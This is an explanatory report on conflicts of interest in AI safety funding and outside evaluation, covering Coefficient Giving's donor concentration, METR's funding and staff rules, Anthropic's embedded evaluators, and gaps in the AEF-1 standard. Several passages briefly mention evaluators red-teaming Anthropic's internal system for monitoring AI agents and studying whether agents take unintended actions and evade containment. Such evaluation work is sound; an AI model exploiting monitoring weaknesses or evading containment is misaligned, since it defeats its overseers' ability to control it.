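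The policy is stricter on friendships than Transformer's code for journalists, which exempts them. It also applies to people at the top of the organisation. Berger mentioned in a footnote to his annual letter that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019. The policy exists to handle ties like this, but the public can't see what the legal team decided about this one.

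The policy defines a conflict of interest as one between an individual's private interests and their duties at Coefficient, so it does not cover conflicts that come from a donor's wealth. The public summary does not limit how much of a fund may come from people who own shares in AI companies. It also does not require these donors to sell their shares first, or bar them from funds that support groups examining their employer.

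Berger did recognise a related danger in his letter. He warned that working with more donors would tempt Coefficient to be cautious, and he wanted it to keep making bets that seem weird. But he was thinking of donors who dislike risk or embarrassment, not donors who would lose money if a grantee's advice became law.

Pooling donations makes it harder for donors and grantees to do each other favours, because donors to the AI fund can't pick the grantees and grantees need not know who contributed. But Coefficient's staff still know which large donors they hope to keep, which puts pressure on them. Coefficient could reduce that pressure by publishing the percentage of each fund that comes from current or former employees of AI companies, even without naming them. It could also reserve a separate fund for groups that evaluate AI companies, and accept money for that fund only from people with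 no stake in those companies.

### Counting donors and counting fortunes

A list of donors can look varied even when most of the money comes from one source. Economists measure concentration by squaring each participant's share of the total and adding the squares. The score is 1 if one donor supplies everything, and it falls towards 0 as the money is spread across more, smaller donors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten donors each supply 10 percent of a fund. Each share squared is 0.01, so the squares add up to 0.10. Now suppose that six of the donors hold their wealth in the same company's stock. Anything that ruins the company ruins all six, so it makes sense to count them as one source supplying 60 percent. The sum is then 0.36 for that source plus 0.04 for the other four donors, or 0.40.

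| Method of counting | Shares | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| By donor | Ten of 10% | 0.10 | 10 |
| By source of wealth | One of 60%, four of 10% | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Coefficient's actual funding in 2025 was more concentrated than either. Good Ventures' share of about 80 percent alone contributes 0.64 to the score. Money from Anthropic's staff could therefore reduce the concentration. If Good Ventures' share fell to 40 percent, Anthropic's employees supplied another 40 percent and two unrelated donors gave 10 percent each, the score by source of wealth would drop to 0.34.

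But that result treats Good Ventures and Anthropic as separate sources. If the couple's own foundation holds their former Anthropic shares, and those shares come to dominate its assets, the two largest sources should count as one with an 80 percent share, and the score is 0.66. Coefficient would then be about as dependent on one source as it was before hundreds of new donors joined. Outsiders can't tell which score is more accurate until the couple disclose who holds the shares.

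The measure is crude because it treats donors who have sold all their shares as if the share price still mattered to them. It also counts Google and Anthropic as unrelated, even though shares in AI companies tend to rise and fall together. And because it measures only the source of the money, a single fortune with no link to AI would score 1 despite being free of this particular conflict.

Few large funders of AI safety have a fortune like that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spends the money of Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences gives away wealth that Eric Schmidt earned at Google, which builds leading models and owns more than a tenth of Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, depends on the value of OpenAI. Adding the foundation to a list of Anthropic donors would protect a grantee if one of the two companies failed,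 but not if the whole industry did.

The Navigation Fund and Vitalik Buterin, whose money comes from cryptocurrency, look more independent of the AI companies. So does the Packard Foundation, which dates from an earlier generation of computing, but its gift to Horizon was small. Public money doesn't depend on any company's share price. But Berger pointed out that the government AI safety institutes in America and Britain have had trouble keeping their staff, and he thinks donors should fill the gap until governments are ready to regulate.

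In January 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced more than $30 million in commitments from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the main ones. As of 2023 the Georgetown center had received nearly all its funding from Open Philanthropy. If that was still true in 2026, the four funders' money came mainly from three fortunes, and the people behind all three have had money in Anthropic or Google.

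## METR and the independence rules for outside evaluators

METR, the evaluator that Bass accused of being on Anthropic's payroll, takes no payment from AI companies and no longer accepts gifts from their employees. Its rules on money are stricter than those of Epoch AI, which sells evaluations to companies whose models it compares. Critics still attacked METR in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed that METR staff work inside the company. Most objections were about ties that a ban on company money doesn't affect.

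### What METR does and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It started by measuring what agents can do, from small software edits to AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take unintended actions, and whether their developers could detect and contain them.

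METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. Much of its recent work consists of reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR's staff read each report, often with information that Anthropic keeps from the public, and METR publishes where it agrees and disagrees. The first review appeared in October 2025, and four more followed by November 2026.

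METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but its rule on gifts from their employees has changed. In 2025 it was still open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half its funding. That limit was generous, since METR could have drawn 49 percent of its funding from people whose employers it assessed. By August 2026, METR stated on its fundraising page that it could not accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

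| Support offered to METR | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from an AI company for an evaluation | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Free use of a company's models | Accepted | Accepted |
| Gifts from senior decision-makers at AI companies | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Gifts from other employees of AI companies | Accepted, up to half of funding | Not accepted |

METR changed the rule before Anthropic's chief executive named it as an evaluator and before Bass attacked it, so the autumn's criticism can't have been the cause. The new rule could cost METR a lot of money. Anthropic's employees and the company's matching gifts are expected to put tens of billions of dollars into charity, and METR has ruled out taking whatever part of that the employees direct. So far it has found money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six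 months.

Free use of models is harder to classify. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free tokens. The newsletter writer SE Gyges objected to this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), and answered the title's question "No". Tokens are the main product these companies sell, and Gyges thinks METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars.

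An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so when a company gives METR free tokens to test the company's own model, that is much like giving an auditor access to its accounts. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those tokens. METR could settle most of this argument by publishing what the free tokens would have cost.

METR's donors may still own shares in AI companies. Its list of supporters includes Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, as well as donors with no obvious stake in an AI company, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't work out how much of METR's money comes from people with AI shares.

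Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic, isn't on the list. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but found that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $71 million includes this grant, the grant accounts for about 14 percent of it. This somewhat supports Bass's claim about METR's income, though METR could probably survive losing a grant of that size.

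### METR's test for staff conflicts

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest among its staff where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes a test from METR's written policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people affected contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust" in the result if METR published all of this.

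The test has people write out the conflict in full, which makes it harder to dismiss as trivial, and record each person's contribution, which shows whether someone checked the charts or wrote the conclusions. It also resembles the GAO's test of whether an auditor appears independent.

METR applies the test to itself, however. Accounting firms also judge their own independence first, but a regulator can overrule them. The word "materially" is also open to interpretation, especially when METR's staff have to guess how much an imaginary outsider would care. And the test covers people who work on an assessment, not donors. A grant from someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares is an institutional conflict, which METR can't remove by choosing the team carefully.

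British research funders set a stricter rule than METR's for the scientists who judge grant applications. UKRI's *Conflicts of interest*, which applies to assessors for the Medical Research Council, treats someone as conflicted whenever their judgement "is seen to be" impaired, and tells assessors to stay out of any application where they may have a conflict. METR's policy allows a conflicted person to keep working if METR discloses the conflict to readers. A large research funder can usually find another reviewer, but METR has about 35 employees, and few people elsewhere have their skills.

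### The proposal to put METR inside Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work alongside the company's staff, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan at once.

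Gyges thought the comparison with banks absurd, mainly because METR is too close to the people it would watch. The evidence came from an earlier METR report, which disclosed that some METR staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR would probably have to rule itself out.

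*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described another such tie. METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies.

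METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR repeated that it takes no funding from the companies. A seat he took afterwards could have influenced the investigation only if he or his wife had expected it. The spokesperson's reply doesn't address that possibility, and Curi reports no evidence for it. AI companies and safety officials defended the ties more generally, saying that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to test models. This explains why the ties exist but gives an outsider little reason to ignore them.

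Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest, which METR could do without anyone's permission. People can't divest friendships as they can shares, but an outside firm could judge which friendships should keep someone off a particular assessment. Readers who now have to trust METR's judgement of its own staff would then have a second opinion.

The complaint that METR has too few staff is weaker. Gyges doubted that its 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, could even record what Anthropic's thousands of staff were doing. A few skilled people can't watch everything or promise that they have found every problem, but they can find important ones if they choose what to examine. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found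 several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

Gyges gave the least weight to Anthropic's ability to end METR's access whenever it likes, but this may be the hardest objection for METR to answer. METR can refuse Anthropic's money and take an employee with a conflict of interest off the work, but it can't do the work without Anthropic's cooperation, and its staff know this when they decide how to word a criticism. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the law backs the supervisor's appointment. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, made the same point about the companies' disclosures, telling Curi that they were good but rested on "goodwill".

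Amodei compared METR to a bank supervisor, and Gyges accused METR of complicity for not correcting the comparison. METR had not claimed such authority at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement about its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, called them informal pilots and denied that METR had audited anything or meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight". By the time Amodei made the comparison, METR had taken on much more, including formal reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It would have helped readers if METR had updated the statement then.

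### Anthropic's terms in October

Anthropic set out its approach on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. It also required that an evaluator not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Judging by its published rules, METR meets the financial condition. Its operational independence is more debatable because it relies on free tokens and access.

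Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools, along with company equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is about a sixth of METR's staff. Irene Solaiman is head of policy at Hugging Face, which was also in early talks to become an evaluator. She said expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access.

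Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material or details of how its models are built (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian for InternetUA). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms protect METR's conclusions fairly well, but Anthropic can still choose not to invite METR back.

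### Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays

Anthropic had already named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

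In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that the money for evaluators ought to come from a pool or from government, and said it was paying them because neither source existed yet. This is a reasonable excuse for a first arrangement, but Anthropic could have made it more convincing by setting a date to stop paying them directly.

Being paid by Anthropic doesn't by itself make Accenture unfit to be an outside evaluator. Listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and American rules rely on other protections to keep those auditors independent. Anthropic would also have little leverage over Accenture by threatening to withdraw its fee. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of it. Losing access to Anthropic would hurt METR far more than losing the contract would hurt Accenture.

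Accenture's wider business with Anthropic is the more serious conflict. Accenture has built much of its own programming around Claude, so it has reasons to want good relations with Anthropic, and a damaging report on Claude would raise questions about its choice of tool. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum opposed using embedded evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate, which on any ordinary reading includes Accenture.

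The letter opposed payment or other rewards that depend on what the evaluator finds, but not fees in general. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and a member of METR's policy staff. Rob Reich, who had debated Berger about the new AI fortunes, also signed, as did Benjamin Buchanan, whose placement in the Biden White House had drawn criticism.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

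Before this, evaluators had tried to write down what independence requires. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for evaluators to fill in, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. METR was an early adopter and used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

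Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum in two blog posts. The first, on 28 November 2026, argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. His examples included Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asked how readers would feel about an oil-industry evaluator funded the same way by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving".

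Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that some of the billionaires had moved their shares into charities and some of the former employees had sold theirs. He answered that the structure mattered more than what any individual had done. This is a fair argument about public trust, but it leaves no step that an evaluator could take on its own. In response, people involved in the Forum privately pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), about what he considered loopholes in AEF-1.

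**Control.** Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that the clause doesn't mention the company's competitors, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. He is right about the wording. The Forum's later letter opposes evaluators "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would include competitors.

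Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire or even still owns the stake. A small holding would probably satisfy both the standard and the letter. American heart specialists have a more useful rule for this situation. If a member of one of their clinical guideline panels has ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion, that member may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

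Section 2.4(3) of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake in it if Anthropic still holds that stake. AEF-1 therefore requires disclosure when a competitor owns shares in an evaluator, whereas Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap on family ties with an invented case. A man who helped found an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would cover this, but ordinary medical rules might not cover it either. Mayo Clinic requires researchers to disclose financial interests of any size, including those of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child, but not those of an adult sister. Bak-Coleman's criticism that the Forum falls short of normal academic practice is therefore less persuasive here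 than elsewhere, though a question about shares given to relatives would be easy to add.

**Employment.** The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, whose consulting contract just ended, or who has a job offer in hand can truthfully answer no. This is Bak-Coleman's strongest point. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and he says every policy he has read covers some past period.

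Bak-Coleman found two people whom such a period would probably have covered. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither man hid his past, since Bak-Coleman found both connections on their own websites, but readers shouldn't have to search for every contributor by name to learn about such connections.

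The question covers only the evaluation staff, not their spouses, so it would not have revealed Christiano's seat at OpenAI's foundation even if he had taken it during the investigation. The GAO standards do cover close relatives.

Section 2.4 weakens several of these criticisms with a general requirement that the evaluator have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer and last month's salary are plainly potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman's narrower claim is that no specific question covers them. An honest and careful evaluator could follow the general requirement and reveal everything on his list, but specific questions are meant to help evaluators who haven't thought about their conflicts or would prefer not to, and a vague requirement is a poor substitute for such questions.

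He also argues that AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose donors' AI shares and can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. The Forum's letter leaves the first gap open, because its minimum conditions cover ownership, business and pay but not what donors own. It does better on the second, calling for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, though no company has to provide either.

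The Forum could fix AEF-1's independence rules in a few lines. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors take up roughly one. The Forum could ask evaluators about their past four years of jobs, consulting and hiring discussions, ask about close relatives' jobs, and require evaluators to name any large donor known to hold AI shares. For some grants, evaluators would have to answer "unknown" to the last question, because nobody has published who now holds the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave up.

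### What happened in METR's November assessment

METR's work inside Anthropic tested all these rules on 5 November 2026, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

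METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR got 1.4 times when it included other companies' models, and published that figure as well. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the current acceleration.

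The headline result wasn't obviously bad for Anthropic, since faster progress appeals to investors and Amodei had already cited it as a reason for the industry to slow down. Other findings were less welcome. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and added that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

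A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing its host could have left out such criticism, especially so close to a flotation. This is the best evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic despite their ties, although it comes from one assessment, and METR still agreed with the company on the question that mattered most.

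Readers can't easily check that agreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and people worried about a race between AI companies should take it seriously, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and the fact that its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

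Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment. That right is much broader than the categories Anthropic described on 15 October, perhaps because METR had started work two months earlier. It is also broader than the Forum's letter would allow, since the letter calls for redactions that expire and protect only specific interests such as intellectual property and security. METR's next assessment will be a better test of the October terms.

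Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence from the public. Investors accept this partly because a public board inspects the auditors' working papers and can punish them for poor work. METR has no such inspector, so readers have to rely on its reputation. Its conflicts of interest therefore matter more than they would if someone else could look at the redacted material.

One of those conflicts concerned an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but readers could learn almost nothing from that answer. METR went beyond the question, as the general duty requires, by disclosing the talks in the assessment. Bak-Coleman learned about them from that disclosure, and METR's critics could not have used them otherwise.

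Disclosure still seems too weak here. A job at Anthropic just before its flotation could come with valuable shares, and the evaluator had an obvious reason not to annoy the people deciding on the offer. Many reasonable outsiders would trust the assessment less if this person had written its conclusions, but their trust would hardly fall if the person had only processed data. American law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. METR could at least copy the heart specialists' rule and let such a person contribute analysis but take no part in the final judgement.

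### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Under stricter rules for METR's staff, Anthropic could still choose and dismiss its evaluators. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would take over that choice. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating AI companies, and assign auditors to them. They compared it to financial auditing rules, under which an independent board overseen by the government accredits auditors.

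Under this plan an auditor could publish an unwelcome report without losing its income, because no single company would control the fees. An audited company also couldn't ask for a friendlier auditor next time. But membership would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could leave. The plan would also do little about friendships or job offers, since accredited auditors would recruit from the same small group of experts as METR.

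An evaluator funded by the government might worry about pleasing an administration instead of a company. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing. METR already receives some public money, from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and having several governments as funders limits the power of each.

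The American government shows little sign of building the clearinghouse soon. Curi reported that the White House preferred the industry to police itself. The companies could start a pool without the government, and Anthropic has said it would prefer one. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on the Accenture partnership, nearly three times what METR raised in six months. Even a modest part of that sum would pay for several evaluators that Anthropic had not picked.

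## Whether the steps restored credibility

No prominent critic is known to have withdrawn a charge after any of these steps. Most continued to make the same criticisms, and a few cited the steps as new evidence for them.

| Who | Tie criticised | Step taken | What it removed | What remained | Cost | Critics afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy's money paid for AI fellows in Congress | Sought more donors | Very little | Near-total reliance on Good Ventures in 2023 | Little | Repeated the charge in 2025 |
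| RAND | Its chief executive helped choose Anthropic's directors | He left Anthropic's trust | His role at Anthropic | Open Philanthropy's grants | A trustee's seat | Cruz still called him a trustee nine months later |
| Dan Hendrycks | Shares in Gray Swan | Gave them up | Any profit from the bill he promoted | Unpaid advisory role; his center's donors | Shares of unknown value | Attacked his donors instead |
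| Good Ventures | Support for causes that attracted ridicule | Dropped them | Responsibility for those grants | AI policy grants | Fell mostly on grantees | Still mock the movement over shrimp |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's funding, disclosed late | Apology and new disclosure rules | Secrecy about sponsors | Sales to AI companies; AI stocks | Little | Not known |
| Tarbell | Donors worried about AI | Names its larger donors | Secrecy about them | 89% of its money from one donor | Gave critics material | Used its disclosures against it |
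| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic shares | Moved them to an unnamed nonprofit | Personal profit, if it was an outright gift | Possible control of the shares | Later gains, probably billions of dollars | Bass made the transfer a new charge |
| Holden Karnofsky | Marriage to Anthropic's president | Disclosed it, later left for Anthropic | His influence over grants | His family's stake in the company | A leading job in philanthropy | Still cite the marriage |
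| Open Philanthropy | One couple's dominance | More donors and a new name | Some dependence, mostly outside AI | About 80% of its money from Good Ventures | Six months' work; some name recognition | Still accuse it of serving Anthropic |
| METR | Closeness to AI companies | Stopped taking gifts from their staff | That income | Free tokens, access and friendships | Possibly very large gifts | Say it is still not independent |

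The last column probably makes the steps look less effective than they were. Satisfied critics would most likely have stopped writing about the subject, and there is no record of who stopped for that reason.

### The political attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks accused a company of having a commercial motive, so nothing that donors or nonprofits had done about their own finances would have answered his criticism.

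Three days later, Semafor's technology editor defended the company's leaders in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti (2025) wrote that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it", basing this on his years of weighing what companies say. He didn't mention anything they had given up, so his defence depended on judging their motives, which conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

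In November, Sacks turned his criticism to the funders. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published about a week before Open Philanthropy changed its name, reported his argument that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid to frighten them. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She put the total at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source.

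In describing the charge, Roytburg doesn't mention that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit earlier that year. Sacks may not have known, since Forbes reported the transfer at around the same time. Knowing would hardly have changed his complaint, because he objected to what the couple's money paid for, and they were still spending it. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson didn't mention the transfer, but stressed the benefits of technology and said that leaders across the political spectrum shared Open Philanthropy's concern about the risks.

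That October, OpenAI made a narrower charge against Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that had worked on California's SB 53. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had earlier worked for Hendrycks's lobbying arm, accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed" and that this raised "legitimate questions". *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as wanting to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals.

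That question had an answer, unlike Sacks's complaint. Encode told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI had not responded since. An OpenAI lawyer described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. But the subpoena also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which OpenAI didn't need in order to find out who paid him. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

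The attacks grew much stronger in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the administration's main objection was that the movement's ideas would make America fall behind China. Trump called the danger a hoax, and someone who believes that has little reason to care whether a particular researcher owns shares.

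Scribner's article also shows that the new name had changed little. Scribner introduced Coefficient Giving as the current name of Open Philanthropy, described the organization as linked to effective altruism, and mentioned its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

A week later, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it had a passage on "The Anthropic knot", meaning the family ties between the Amodeis and Karnofsky. Karnofsky's move to Anthropic had ended his influence over grants, but it also made the adviser's story easier to tell.

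The memo also accused effective altruists of valuing "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. Good Ventures had dropped both causes in 2024, though it later reconsidered digital minds. Moskovitz had been right that opponents would use these causes in their attacks, but dropping them gave little protection, because the memo was about the whole movement and other donors had taken over the work. Amodei has also tried to distance himself, insisting that he isn't a member of the movement, but the memo still put him at its foundation.

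The steps mattered just as little to critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. A billionaire can't answer that criticism by moving his shares to a foundation. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

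In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) traced much of September's campaign to accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, though some of the busiest critics had no known ties.

### Critics who used the steps as evidence

The critics who paid most attention to the steps were those who studied funding closely. Bass knew that Moskovitz had moved his Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, and he built his case around the transfer. The transfer made it harder to accuse Moskovitz of personal greed, and Bass mostly didn't. But he could now say that everyone the nonprofit might fund had an interest in Anthropic's success, which is a charge against many more people.

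The Chinese technology site ifanr reported that the post had nearly 6 million views within days and that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, had reposted it. LeCun had long dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, so his repost doesn't show that Bass changed anyone's mind.

Gyges similarly used METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties against it, but also praised METR for its professionalism and candour. This is the only clear case here of a critic giving credit for disclosure, and it did not soften Gyges's conclusion.

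In October 2026, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, examined several groups' published finances. It connected Encode to effective altruism through the supporters named on Encode's website, and used the Forecasting Research Institute's transparency page to show that Coefficient paid for most of the institute's work. A year earlier, Kwon had criticised Encode for disclosing too little. A small nonprofit may reasonably conclude that it will be attacked however much it discloses, but the two attacks differ in quality. Kwon's insinuation depended on what people didn't know, whereas readers could check Wang's facts about funding and see that some of the other evidence was thin, such as the institute having an account on the Effective Altruism Forum.

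Bak-Coleman's posts are the closest thing to a direct test, because he wrote about the evaluators both before and after reading their independence rules. If anything, he was harsher afterward, writing that the rules "paint independence over" evaluations he considered captured. But publishing the rules made his complaints more useful. His first post was largely about people's past jobs, including those of Page Hedley, who runs a standards group called Guidelight and had worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. His second named clauses that the Forum could rewrite.

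### How the movement has answered

Effective altruists have mostly responded by explaining themselves better. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, draws on interviews with people who attended the movement's conference in New York in mid-October. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He saw the attention as a chance to open up, because people were curious. He also pointed out that for many years, much more of the movement's money had gone to global health than to AI.

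This is nearly the opposite of Moskovitz's decision to explain less. It may reassure people who think the movement is a cult, the word the *New York Post* had used, but it does less for people worried about conflicts of interest, because none of the leaders quoted offered to change any financial arrangements or publish anything about them. The same article also mentioned Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei.

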